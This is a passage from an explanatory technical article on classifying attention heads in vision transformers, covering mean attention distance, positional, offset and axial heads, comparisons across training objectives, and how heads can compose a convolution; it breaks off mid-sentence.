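# Classifying attention heads in vision transformers

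## Attention heads in a vision transformer

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes information between those vectors through many small units called attention heads. For each patch, an attention head determines which other patches to read and what to copy from them. A mid-sized model has 144 heads. Nobody assigns their functions in advance, so any division of labour among them develops during training. Classifying the heads means looking for that division after training by sorting them according to some property that holds across images. The property may be how far across the image a head reaches (which separates local from global heads), whether position or visual content determines where it attends, which region it selects, or what it adds to the model's representation of the image.

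Researchers classify attention heads partly to understand how the model works. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?*, held weekly discussions with five deep-learning researchers and found that people who design these models were often unsure which heads are important, how strongly near and distant patches attend to each other, and whether a head's pattern is related to the image's content. Head labels are also used for practical purposes. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used them to find and remove heads that carried a misleading cue, and to search images by a single property such as colour or texture. *DeAR* (2026) sorts heads by role as groundwork for adapting a model that handles both images and text.

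### From pixels to tokens

Most of this research is on the design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*. The most studied version of that design is ViT-B/16, where B stands for "Base" and 16 is the width of a patch in pixels.

For example, a vision transformer with 16×16-pixel patches divides a 224×224-pixel colour photograph into a 14×14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch contains 768 numbers, three colour values for each pixel, and a learned matrix maps these to a new 768-number vector called the patch token. The model then adds a CLS token (short for "classification") to the front of the sequence, bringing the total to 197 tokens. The CLS token doesn't correspond to any patch and starts out the same for every image. Its final state usually serves as the summary of the image.

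These tokens pass through 12 layers. In each layer, 12 attention heads working in parallel move information between tokens, and then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. The 12 layers have 144 heads in total. Larger versions have more heads. ViT-Large, for example, has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 in all.

The number of tokens stays at 197 from the first layer to the last, so patch token 40 in layer 10 still has a place on the grid, and a researcher can draw it there over the photograph. But by layer 10 its vector may contain information from anywhere in the image, so a map of the tokens a late head attends to doesn't show exactly which pixels the head uses.

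### What one head computes

A head multiplies each token by three learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. In ViT-B/16 each has 64 numbers, because the model divides its width of 768 evenly among 12 heads. Stacking the vectors for all tokens gives three tables Q, K and V, and the head computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the length of a query, here 64. The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, a number that is large when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing by √d keeps these scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The softmax then exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the weights belonging to one token sum to 1. Those weights, drawn over the image, are the token's attention map in that head. Multiplying by V takes the weighted average of the value vectors, and a fourth learned matrix,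 the output matrix, maps the 64 numbers of the result back to 768.

For example, suppose an image has three patches (left, middle and right), each vector has four entries, and there is no CLS token. The left patch has the query (1, 1, 1, 1).

| Patch read | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 |
| Middle | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 |
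| Right | (2, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 |

The left patch gives about two thirds of its attention to the right patch. If the three values are (10, 0, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 10, 0), the weighted average is (0.90, 2.45, 6.65, 0), which comes mostly from the right patch.

If the right patch instead had the value (0, 0, 0, 10), every weight in the table would stay the same, but the result would become (0.90, 2.45, 0, 6.65). If the values were the original ones but the output matrix multiplied the third number by zero, the attention map would still show the largest weight on the right patch, but nothing from that patch would reach the output.

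In an attention head, the queries and keys determine which tokens the head attends to, and the values and output matrix determine what information it passes on from them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made this separation explicit for language models, and the algebra is the same for images. The attention weights depend on the query and key matrices only through the product W_QᵀW_K, and what an attended token contributes depends on the value and output matrices only through the product W_OW_V. Classifying heads by their attention maps describes where they attend, but may give no information about what they pass on.

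In ViT-B/16, each head's table of attention weights has 197×197 entries, or 38,809. All 144 heads produce about 5.6 million weights per image, so any classification has to start by compressing them.

### Position embeddings

The attention formula does not include patch positions, so if the patches were shuffled, the head would compute the same results in the shuffled order. The model therefore needs position as an additional input.

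The original ViT learns an absolute position embedding for each of the 197 places in the sequence and adds it to the token before the first layer. These embeddings initially contain no information about rows and columns. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that, after training, neighbouring patches had similar embeddings, as did patches in the same row or column. They also compared alternatives by fitting a linear classifier on five labelled images per class. Accuracy was 61.4% with no position information, 64.2% with the standard embeddings, and 64.0% both with separate row and column embeddings and with embeddings of the relative distance between patches. Position information therefore improved accuracy, but the way it was encoded made little difference. Chen, Xie and He (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, used fixed two-dimensional sine and cosine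 patterns and found that removing them reduced accuracy only slightly. They noted that this could also mean the model made too little use of position.

Adding position to content has a consequence for anyone who wants to separate the two. Write the token for patch i, as it enters the first layer, as cᵢ + pᵢ, the content part plus the position part, and write M for W_QᵀW_K. Leaving aside normalisation and the division by √d, the score between patches i and j is

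(cᵢ + pᵢ)ᵀM(cⱼ + pⱼ) = cᵢᵀMcⱼ + cᵢᵀMpⱼ + pᵢᵀMcⱼ + pᵢᵀMpⱼ

The last term is the same for every image. A head attends by position when this term dominates and by content when the first term dominates. The two middle terms combine content and position. In deeper layers the tokens also mix the two, so content and position can be cleanly separated only at the start of the network.

Rotary position embeddings, which some newer vision transformers use, work differently. The model adds nothing to the tokens. Inside each attention layer it takes the numbers of every query and key in pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the patch's position, with some pairs following the row and others the column. For a query q in column m and a key k in column n, with R standing for rotation,

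(R(mθ)q) · (R(nθ)k) = q · R((n − m)θ)k

The attention score depends on the positions m and n only through their difference, n − m. Two patches two columns apart therefore have the same relative rotation at the left edge of the image as at the right. Values are not rotated, so position affects which patches a head attends to but does not directly affect what it copies from them. The four-term sum above does not apply to such a model, because position multiplies content.

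Vision transformers also lack a causal mask. GPT-style language models learn to predict the next word, and a mask prevents each token from attending to later ones. An image has no such order, and *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) describes a layout in which each token can attend to all the others. A causal mask on 197 tokens would leave 19,503 of the 38,809 attention weights, and the top-left patch could not attend to any other patch. Without a mask, heads can attend up, down, left or right from any patch, which matters when comparing them with heads in language models.

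### The residual stream

A head does not overwrite the tokens it updates. Each layer adds its result to what was there before:

z′ = attention(z) + z, and then z″ = MLP(z′) + z′

with a normalisation step before each operation. The running sum that every layer reads from and adds to is the residual stream. Papers usually describe the 12 head results as joined end to end and then multiplied by one large output matrix, which makes the heads look entangled. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this equals giving each head its own slice of the matrix and adding up the 12 products. Heads in the same layer are therefore independent of one another, and their contributions simply add.

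Apart from normalisation, the CLS token's final vector in ViT-B/16 is therefore a sum of 157 terms: the starting vector, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. Gandelsman and colleagues split each head's output further, into one part for every token the head attended to, so a researcher can measure how much a given patch contributed through a given head.

Breaking the model's output into contributions from each component counts only direct contributions. The output of a head in layer 3 also feeds into layers 4 to 12, but its effect on their outputs is counted as part of their contributions. For an early head, this indirect effect may be most of its total effect.

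### Training objectives

Models with identical layers can learn different heads, because the training objective determines what the heads are useful for. Six objectives recur in this literature, including the following four. Training on labels, as in the original ViT, makes the model predict an image's category from the final CLS token. CLIP trains an image model and a text model together, so that an image's vector lies close to the vector for its own caption and far from those of other captions. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, which trains a student network without labels to match the output of a teacher network on a different crop of the same image. The teacher is a running average of past students. MoCo v3, which Chen and colleagues studied, makes the model pick out the vector of a second crop of the same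 image from among the vectors of other images.

The remaining two hide part of the image. MAE (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021, *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*) typically removes 75% of the patches and runs the transformer on the remaining 49. A small second network, which is discarded after training, then fills in the missing pixels. *BEiT* (Bao, Dong and colleagues, 2021) masks roughly 40% of the patches and trains the model to predict which of 8,192 entries in a fixed visual vocabulary belongs at each masked place.

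In the first four methods, the training signal usually reaches the model through the CLS token. MAE and BEiT compute their loss on the hidden patches, so the CLS token has no target of its own. A map of what the CLS token attends to may therefore mean something different in the two groups.

### Three kinds of evidence for a head's type

The attention pattern is the easiest evidence to collect, since the model computes it anyway. A researcher can inspect the map for one image or average over many images to see what stays constant. Walmer and colleagues averaged over 5,000 images. If a head's map hardly changes from image to image, it probably doesn't depend on image content. However, the pattern covers only the query-key half of the head. In the toy example, a patch received two thirds of the attention but contributed nothing.

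A head's output provides the other half of the evidence. This output is unusually easy to interpret in CLIP because image and text vectors share one space. Gandelsman and colleagues took the vector a head adds to the image representation and looked for phrases whose vectors point the same way. A model trained without text has no text vectors to compare with. The method also counts only direct contributions, so it misses a head's indirect effects.

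Removal, or ablation, tests whether the model depends on the head. Li and colleagues set a head's attention weights to zero, which deletes its output. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced a component's direct contribution with its average over a set of images, which deletes only what varies from image to image. The two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same head. Suppose the toy head's average result over many images were (1.00, 2.40, 6.60, 0). Replacing (0.90, 2.45, 6.65, 0) with that average would change almost nothing, while zeroing would remove a large vector that later layers had adapted to during training.

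A small effect is also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues noted that later layers may compensate for a missing head, so they measured the change in the head's own layer as well as in the final prediction. *Beyond Head Importance* (Yang, Liu and Nie, 2026) dealt with redundancy in video transformers by removing heads in groups. In each of 3,000 trials, the researchers chose a random quarter of a model's 384 heads, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured the loss of accuracy. A head's importance was the average loss over all the trials in which it was removed. This score measures how much the model relies on a head, but two heads that do different things can have the same score. Identifying a head's type by removing it requires comparing the damage across tasks or kinds of image.

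## Local and global heads, measured by attention distance

The simplest way to sort heads is by how far they look. In a local head, patches attend mostly to their neighbours, and in a global head they attend across the image. Mean attention distance turns this into a number. It takes the distance from a patch to every patch it attends to, weights each distance by the attention, and adds up the results. For a patch i at grid position rᵢ, which gives attention Aᵢⱼ to patch j,

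Dᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖

The head's mean attention distance is the average of Dᵢ over all patches in an image, and then over many images.

For example, suppose a patch gives 50% of its attention to itself, 30% to its right-hand neighbour, and 20% to a patch three columns across and four rows down.

| Patch read | Distance in patches | Weight | Weight × distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
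| Right-hand neighbour | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Three across, four down | 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The total is 1.3 patches. With 16-pixel patches, that is 20.8 pixels, or 0.093 of the width of a 224-pixel image. Papers use different units. Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who applied the measure to the original ViT, reported distances in pixels. Walmer and colleagues scaled the grid to a square with sides of length 1 to compare models with different patch sizes.

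The CLS token has no position on the grid, so its distance from a patch is undefined. *Investigating Vision Transformer representations* (Roy Gosthipaty and Paul, 2022) provides working code for the measure, which deletes the CLS token's row and column from the attention table and leaves the other weights unchanged. According to a comment in the code, each patch's weights add up to 1, but this is no longer true once the CLS column is deleted. In effect, attention to the CLS token counts as attention at distance zero. If the patch in the example gave 40% of its attention to the CLS token and divided the rest in the same proportions as before, the code would return 0.78 patches instead of 1.3, which would misleadingly make the head look more local. Rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 would avoid this.

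### What uniform attention would give

A distance of 0.3 or 0.5 means little without something to compare it with. The natural baseline is a head that attends equally to every patch. Its mean attention distance is close to the average distance between two random points in a square, which for a square of side 1 is

(2 + √2 + 5 ln(1 + √2)) / 15 ≈ 0.52

A head that ignores distance altogether has an attention distance of about 0.52 image widths, which is about 7.3 patches, or 117 pixels, on a 14×14 grid. This is far below the largest possible distance, the diagonal, which is 1.41 image widths.

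The baseline also depends on where the patch is. The average distance to the rest of the image is 0.38 from the centre and 0.77 from a corner. A uniform head therefore has about twice the attention distance at a corner as at the centre, even though it spreads its attention evenly in both cases. Averaging over all patches removes this effect, but it remains in comparisons between single patches.

The same two numbers apply when every patch attends to a single point. The mean distance is 0.38 if that point is the centre of the image and 0.77 if it is a corner. Walmer and colleagues found that late heads in DINO and MoCo tend to focus on the main object, which photographers usually place near the middle. Such a head could have a mean distance below the uniform baseline even if it has no bias toward nearby patches.

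### Early measurements on label-trained models

Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured attention distance on 128 images, in a model with 16 heads per layer. In the lowest layers, some heads attended to most of the image, while others attended to small regions at or near the query patch. Distance increased with depth for all heads, and in the second half of the network most heads attended widely.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared this model with a hybrid, in which a ResNet processes the image before the transformer does. A ResNet is a convolutional network, so each layer computes features from small windows of neighbouring positions, and the area of the image that influences each feature grows gradually over many layers. The hybrid had fewer strongly local heads in its early layers. They suggested that early local heads may serve the same function as the early layers of a convolutional network,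 so a transformer needs them less when it follows a ResNet.

In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) repeated the measurement on 5,000 images. Their main models were trained on JFT-300M, an internal Google dataset of about 300 million labelled images. They plotted the heads of the two lowest and two highest layers, sorted by attention distance. The lowest layers contained both local and global heads, while every head in the highest layers was global. This became the standard picture of a vision transformer.

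When ViT-Large and ViT-Huge were trained only on ImageNet, the standard public dataset of about 1.3 million training images, their lowest layers did not develop local heads. The models also performed much worse than when trained on more data. For example, Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViT-L/16 reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet after training on ImageNet alone and 87.1% after training on JFT-300M first. With ImageNet alone, it did slightly worse than the smaller ViT-B/16, which reached 77.9%.

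Raghu and colleagues concluded that using local information early may be important for strong performance. This is plausible, since convolutional networks have this property built in. But their comparison varies the amount of training data, and both locality and accuracy change with it. Scarce data could reduce locality and accuracy separately, in which case the missing local heads would be a symptom of poor training and adding them would not help much. An experiment that forced early heads to be local while holding the data fixed would distinguish between these explanations.

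### Do local and global heads compute different things?

Heads that attend over different distances might still produce similar features. To test this, Raghu and colleagues took subsets of the first layer's heads, from the most local to the most global, and measured how similar each subset's output was to features from the early layers of a ResNet.

Two networks have no neurons in common, so the researchers could not compare their features one by one. They used centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which compares how each network arranges the same set of images. For each network, one builds a table K or L whose entries are the dot products between the representations of every pair of images. After centring both tables, one computes

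CKA = (K · L) / √((K · K)(L · L))

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up. The result is 1 if the two networks place the images in the same arrangement, up to rotation and overall scale, and it falls as the arrangements diverge.

The most local heads were the most similar to the early ResNet layers, and similarity fell steadily as mean attention distance rose. This is good evidence that attention distance captures a real difference between heads, because the similarity score is computed from the heads' outputs, not their attention maps. The test also needs no cutoff between local and global heads, since it uses only their order. However, it covers only the first layer, and it shows that the global heads' features are unlike a ResNet's without showing what those heads compute.

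To see how far information had travelled by a given layer, Raghu and colleagues also measured how strongly each input pixel affected the feature at the centre of the grid, averaging over 32 images. In the lower layers, the region that affected this feature was larger in the ViT than in the ResNet, and midway through the ViT it became much more global. The region stayed strongly centred on the patch's own location because the residual stream carries each patch's earlier content forward. When they measured the attention output before it was added to the residual stream, the dependence on the central patch was much weaker.

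Mean attention distance measures how far a single head attends on average, but a token's final content depends on all the heads across all the layers and on what the residual stream preserves. Even after a layer full of global heads, each patch token can still mostly hold information about its own patch. Several layers of local heads can also together carry information a long way across the image.

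### The same measurement across training objectives

Both early studies measured models trained on labels. Walmer and colleagues asked whether the pattern depends on the training objective. They compared six ViT-B/16 models, one trained on labels and the others with CLIP, DINO, MoCo v3, MAE and BEiT. They used 100 images from each of 50 ImageNet categories.

Most layers mixed local and global heads, as Raghu and colleagues had found. But in all six models, the first layers had more global heads than the layers just after them. Average attention distance started high and dropped around layers 3 to 6. After that, it depended on the training objective. In the label-trained model, CLIP, DINO and MoCo, it rose again, and the last layers had only global heads. In MAE and BEiT, it stayed lower, and the late layers kept a varied set of heads.

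The split probably reflects what each model has to produce. MAE and BEiT must fill in hidden patches throughout the image, so detail about particular places stays useful through the last layers. The other four objectives mostly depend on a summary of the whole image. BEiT has another reason to keep local heads, because it has no separate decoder and its last layers must turn the representation back into patches. The lack of a decoder can't be the whole explanation, though, since MAE has one and still kept local heads in its late layers.

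The amount of training data doesn't explain the split either. DINO, MoCo, MAE and BEiT all trained on the same ImageNet images without labels, and they still divided by objective. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, though, because the four used different image distortions during training. For example, MAE used only random crops, while DINO and MoCo also altered colours and blurred images.

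Walmer and colleagues then extended the measurement to 20 models, from ViT-Small to ViT-Huge, with patches from 8 to 32 pixels wide. Attention distances in the label-trained, CLIP, DINO and MoCo models again started high, dipped and rose, while MAE's stayed lower in the later layers. The researchers concluded that the training objective largely determines the order of local and global processing, and that model size and patch size make little difference.

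It is less clear why any model would have global heads in its first layers. In DINO's first three layers, Walmer and colleagues saw some CLS-token attention maps with a repeating grid-like pattern. They suggested that these heads collect a sparse, low-resolution copy of the image, which would be especially helpful with 8-pixel patches, where the model has 784 patches to process. They did not test this hypothesis by removing the heads.

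### Why the studies disagree

The dip in layers 3 to 6 contradicts the idea of a steady progression from local to global, and Walmer and colleagues noted the conflict with Raghu and colleagues. Part of the conflict arises because Raghu and colleagues' main plot shows only the two lowest and two highest layers, so a dip between them would not appear.

The two groups also summarised layers differently. Suppose one layer has six heads with a distance of 0.10 and six with a distance of 0.60, and the next has twelve heads with a distance of 0.30. The average falls from 0.35 to 0.30, so the second layer is more local by that measure, even though all the very local heads are in the first. A model's early layers can therefore contain local heads and still be more global on average than its later layers.

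Dosovitskiy and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with the dip, because they plotted attention distance across the whole network and reported that it increased with depth for all heads. Model size probably doesn't explain the difference, since Walmer and colleagues found the dip in both large and small models.

The amount of training data is a better candidate. Raghu and colleagues had shown that large models trained on too little data lack local heads in their lowest layers, which would raise the average attention distance there. Of the six models that Walmer and colleagues compared, four were trained only on ImageNet, and the one trained with labels was trained on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21k and then on ImageNet. Both datasets are much smaller than JFT-300M. But the sixth model, CLIP, was trained on 400 million captioned images and still had the high start and the dip.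 So a shortage of data can't be the only cause, though it may matter among models trained with labels.

In measurements on 1,000 images, Roy Gosthipaty and Paul found more global attention in a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-21k than in one trained on ImageNet alone. Raghu and colleagues had found that more data made early heads more local. The two results are compatible if extra data shortens the attention distance of some early heads and lengthens that of later ones, but they show that more data does not always make attention more local.

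Roy Gosthipaty and Paul also found less global attention in a transformer trained with distillation, meaning that it learned partly by imitating a convolutional network's predictions. The transformer may have picked up the convolutional network's short reach from those predictions, but some of the apparent shortening could come from the code used to measure it. The distilled model has an extra token besides the CLS token, and the code discards the attention to both without rescaling the rest. If patches give the two tokens more attention together than they would give one, the measured distance falls even if attention within the image stays the same.

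On balance, the dip is well supported for publicly available models, because it appears across several objectives and sizes. It is uncertain whether the JFT-300M models also have it. Running the same version of the code on every layer of both sets of models would mostly settle this.

### Pixels as tokens

A standard vision transformer has some locality built in, because each patch of pixels enters the model as one token. Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches*, removed this locality by making every pixel its own token, with learned position embeddings. The computation needed for attention grows with the square of the number of tokens, so they shrank ImageNet images to 28×28 pixels. This produced 784 tokens per image, compared with 196 for an otherwise similar model with 2×2-pixel patches. The pixel model was slightly more accurate at this size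 (76.1% against 75.7%).

The two models had similar attention distances in the last four layers. They differed mainly in the first four, where the pixel model attended more to small groups of nearby pixels. Its architecture did not specify which pixels were neighbours, so it must have learned from the images that nearby pixels are useful to combine.

This fits well with the hybrid result. One pixel contains almost no information about shape, so a pixel model has to combine neighbouring pixels before it can detect an edge. A 2×2 patch already combines a few pixels, and a ResNet's output combines information from many more. Early local heads are more common when the input has had less local processing. The evidence comes from a few models, and the studies differ in more than the input stage, but it gives a more specific account of what these heads are for than attention distance alone.

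### Newer models with rotary positions

Most of these distance measurements come from models that add a position embedding to each patch at the start. Many newer models, including DINOv3 (2025), use rotary embeddings instead, which supply position inside each attention layer. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) compared four models of each kind. They shuffled the patches' content so that only position could make the patches' vectors similar, then measured whether patches close together on the grid had similar vectors. They did not measure attention distance in this comparison.

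In the models with added embeddings, this spatial structure was present from the start. In a label-trained ViT-B it reached 93% of its peak after two layers. The rotary models started with none and reached 68–100% of their peak after four layers. Their early heads therefore have to build the structure that the other models receive with the input. This is a reason to expect different heads in the first few layers, and the dip in layers 3 to 6 may not carry over to rotary models.

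Rotary models also differ from one another. Mannes and colleagues found that DINOv3 ended with 85% of its normal spatial structure when only the first six layers kept their rotations, and 50% when only the last six did. Another rotary ViT-B showed the opposite pattern, with 48% for the first six layers and 71% for the last six.

The problem of tokens without a position is more serious in DINOv3, which has register tokens (extra tokens that belong to no patch) as well as a CLS token. Mannes and colleagues found that the registers accounted for about four fifths of DINOv3's spatial structure after four layers. An attention distance computed only between patches leaves out attention to and from the registers. If the code doesn't rescale the weights, attention to the registers will also make heads look more local than they are.

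### What the average hides

Very different heads can have the same mean attention distance. For example, on a grid large enough that the edges don't matter, the following three attention maps all have a mean distance of 4 patches. The first puts all its weight on the patch four places to the left of the query patch. The second puts half its weight on the query patch and half on the patch eight places to the left. The third spreads its weight evenly over the 113 patches in a disc of radius six centered on the query patch.

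Two further measures help to tell them apart. Entropy measures how widely a patch spreads its attention:

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ log₂ Aᵢⱼ

It is 0 bits when all the weight is on one patch, and log₂ n bits when the weight is equal over n patches. For a uniform head on a 14×14 grid it is 7.6 bits. Mean attention offset, which Nguyen and colleagues also reported, is the distance from a patch to the centre of its attention map:

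Oᵢ = ‖rᵢ − Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ rⱼ‖

| Attention map | Mean distance | Entropy | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on a patch four to the left | 4 | 0 bits | 4 |
| Half on itself, half eight to the left | 4 | 1 bit | 4 |
| Even over a disc of radius six | 4 | 6.8 bits | 0 |

The offset separates the disc from the other two, since the disc is centred on the patch. The offset is four places both for a head that attends four places to the left and for one that splits its attention equally between the patch itself and the patch eight places to the left, but entropy separates these two heads.

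Even distance, entropy and offset together can fail to distinguish two heads. A head that puts half its weight three places to the left and half five places to the left has a distance of 4, an entropy of 1 bit and an offset of 4, the same as the head that splits its attention between itself and a patch eight away. Yet the first attends to a small area to the left, while the second combines a patch with a distant one. Their entropy is the same because it doesn't depend on where the patches are. Measuring how far the attention spreads around its own centre would distinguish them, giving 1 for the first head and 4 for the second.

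The offset also has pitfalls. It can never be larger than the mean distance, because movements in different directions partly cancel when averaged. Nguyen and colleagues wrote that the pixel model's first layer attends to regions far from the current pixel, although its mean distance suggests that the overall size of the attention can be small. For any one head, however, a large offset rules out a small mean distance. A head that attends to a compact area far away has a large mean distance and a small spread around the area's centre.

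A uniform head also has a nonzero offset. Its attention map is always centred on the middle of the image, so patches near the edge have large offsets, and the average length over all patches is 0.38 of the image's width. Averaging the offsets as vectors and then taking the length works better for finding heads that consistently attend in one direction. The vectors cancel to zero for a uniform head, but they add up for a head that always attends four patches to the left, except at patches near the left edge that have nothing four patches away.

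Averaging over images also affects the measures differently. Mean distance is the same whether one averages the distances or first averages each patch's attention map over the images, but entropy is not. If a head attends to a single patch in every image but to a different one each time, its entropy is 0 in each image, while its average map is spread out and has high entropy. For the same reason, mean distance can't be used to determine whether a head's attention depends on position or content. A head that always attends to a fixed place and one that attends to matching textures can have the same mean distance.

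A head with a high mean attention distance may not be gathering information from across the image. Walmer and colleagues found that many heads in the late layers of the label-trained and CLIP models attend to the same few seemingly arbitrary patches. If these attention sinks are far from most patches, they produce a high mean distance regardless of what information the head takes from them.

### Where to draw the line

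Attention distance is continuous, so any boundary between local and global heads is a choice. One could call a head local if its distance is below 0.26, which is half the uniform baseline and about 3.6 patches on a 14×14 grid. On that grid, the disc in the example above has a distance of 0.29, just above this boundary, yet for a patch near the middle it covers 113 of the 196 patches. Raising the boundary to 0.30 would classify a head as local even if it attends to more than half the image.

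The same cutoff can also classify the same behaviour differently at different patch sizes. A head that attends only to the adjacent patch has a distance of 0.036 with 8-pixel patches, 0.071 with 16-pixel patches and 0.143 with 32-pixel patches. With a cutoff of 0.10, it would count as local in the first two models but not in the third. A cutoff measured in patches would classify all three heads the same way, but four patches cover a seventh of the image's width on a 28×28 grid and more than half of it on a 7×7 grid.

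Many analyses don't need a cutoff between local and global heads. Ranking heads by distance was enough for the ResNet comparison, and plotting every head shows whether a layer has two separate groups or a continuous range. Researchers who do need labels can report how many heads change category when the cutoff moves. They can also keep the share of each head's attention that falls on each successive ring of neighbours, to distinguish heads with the same average distance.

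## Heads that attend by position

Mean attention distance can't separate heads that attend by position from heads that attend by content, so researchers also need to measure the direction of attention and check whether it stays the same across patches and images. If it does, the head is a positional head, meaning its attention depends mainly on where patches lie rather than what they show.

### Aligned averaging

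Walmer and colleagues looked for such heads by averaging attention maps after lining them up on the current patch. For one head in ViT-B/16, the steps are:

1. Take one patch's attention map, a 14×14 grid of weights.
2. Shift the map so that the current patch is at the centre. The patch can come from anywhere in the image, so it takes a 27×27 array to hold every possible displacement.
3. Do the same for all 196 patches in 5,000 images, and average the 980,000 shifted maps.

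If a head always attends to the patch one place to the left, the average without the shift spreads its weight almost evenly over the image, because each patch has a different left-hand neighbour. The shift moves that weight into the cell just left of the centre.

Fewer patches contribute to cells far from the centre. For example, only 98 of the 196 patches have another patch seven columns to their right. If every cell's total is divided by 196, a head with uniform attention will seem to attend twice as strongly to the centre as to a cell seven columns away, and will look like a broad local head. Dividing each total by the number of patches that have another patch at that displacement removes the effect.

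### Strict, soft, axial and offset heads

Walmer and colleagues found four kinds of local head in the aligned maps. Strict local heads give almost all their attention to the current patch, while soft local heads spread it over the surrounding neighbourhood. Axial local heads attend along the patch's row, column or both. Offset local heads attend to a point or region at a fixed displacement from the current patch, typically the adjacent patch in one direction.

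Offset heads can distinguish left from right, which symmetrical heads can't. Suppose a feature has the value 8 in the left-hand patch, 2 in the current patch and 0 in the right-hand patch. A soft head with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 returns 3, and it still returns 3 if the left and right patches swap places. A head that attends only to the left-hand patch returns 8 before the swap and 0 after it.

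All six ViT-B/16 models and all 20 models in the wider comparison had offset heads. Some of the larger models also had diagonal offsets. In models trained with labels or with CLIP, DINO or MoCo, offset heads typically occur only in the first three to six layers, but MAE and BEiT models also have them in deeper layers. This fits the pattern of attention distances described earlier.

An aligned map doesn't prove that position alone determines a head's attention. Neighbouring patches tend to look alike, so a head that attends to similar patches would also have an aligned map with a blob around the centre, like a soft local head's. Similarity doesn't explain an offset head well, since it gives no reason to prefer the left-hand neighbour to the right-hand one. A direct test would be to shuffle the patches' content while leaving the position signal in place, as Mannes and colleagues did when they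 measured spatial structure. A positional head would keep its aligned map after the shuffle.

### Plotting queries and keys together

Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AttentionViz*, found similar heads by plotting queries and keys. Their tool reduces a head's query and key vectors to two or three dimensions and draws those of several images in a single scatterplot. The aim is for a query to lie close to the keys it attends to most. Distance and attention are related because

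‖q − k‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖k‖² − 2 q·k

If all the vectors had the same length, the key nearest a query would have the largest dot product with it and so receive the most attention. In practice the lengths vary, and the queries and keys can form separate clouds. The tool can reduce both problems with two adjustments that leave every attention weight unchanged. Adding the same vector v to every key adds q·v to all of a query's scores, which has no effect after the softmax, so the tool can move the centre of the keys onto the centre of the queries. Multiplying every query by a constant c and dividing every key by c leaves the dot products unchanged, so the tool can choose the c that makes distance follow the dot product most closely.

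After these adjustments, the average rank correlation between distance and dot product was −0.873 in ViT-32, a model with 32-pixel patches, and −0.884 in its 16-pixel counterpart. A value of −1 would mean that a nearer key always had a higher dot product. Reducing the vectors to a flat plot adds its own distortion, and one researcher interviewed by Yeh and colleagues questioned whether such plots can be trusted. The tool therefore also draws the strongest attention weights as arrows on the image, so users can check a pattern directly.

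Yeh and colleagues coloured the points by row and column and found four heads in layers 1 and 2 of ViT-32 that grouped each patch with its nearest neighbour to the left, right, above or below. In layers 3 and 4, they found heads that attended to all the patches in the same row or column. These heads match the offset and axial heads in the aligned maps. The ViT-32 plots contained only 10 images per head, so they are weaker evidence than an average over 5,000 images, but the agreement between two quite different methods is reassuring.

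Heads that attend across a whole row are hard to classify by distance. If every patch in a row attends evenly to all n patches in that row, the mean attention distance is (n² − 1)/(3n) patches, which is about a third of the image's width on both a 7×7 and a 14×14 grid. Such a head would count as global under the cutoff of 0.26 discussed earlier, even though each patch attends only within its own row.

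Yeh and colleagues also found a head in ViT-32's first layer in which each patch attended only to itself. The correlation between its query and key matrices was 0.94, which helps to explain the pattern. If both were the same matrix W, the score between tokens x and y would be Wx · Wy, and a token's score with itself would be ‖Wx‖². If the projected vectors also all had the same length, no other token could score higher.

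This casts doubt on whether the head is positional. It attends to the same relative position every time, but apparently because it compares tokens and each token is most similar to itself. Position embeddings help it distinguish patches that look identical, such as two patches of plain sky. A strict local head in an aligned map could therefore be using position, content or both. To help settle this, one could copy a patch's pixels to another place and check whether the head's attention splits between the two copies.

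### How nine heads make a convolution

Offset heads have a precise relation to convolutional networks. A convolutional layer with a 3×3 kernel takes a pixel and its eight neighbours, multiplies each by its own weight matrix, and adds the results:

output(q) = Σ_Δ W_Δ x(q + Δ)

Here q is the current pixel, Δ runs over the nine displacements from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), and the matrices W_Δ are the same everywhere in the image.

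A head that puts all its attention on the pixel at displacement Δ from the query pixel q outputs W_OW_V x(q + Δ), where W_V and W_O are its value and output matrices. This output is one term of a convolution. Since the outputs of heads in the same layer add up, nine heads, one for each displacement in a 3×3 neighborhood, compute a full 3×3 convolution.

*On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers* (Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi, 2019) proves that a self-attention layer with N heads can express any convolution with a √N×√N kernel if it uses a relative position encoding of at least three dimensions. Such an encoding adds a term to the attention score that depends only on the displacement between two pixels. The convolution can have at most as many output channels as the width of a head or of the layer's output, whichever is smaller.

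Their proof sets the content part of the score to zero and gives each head the score

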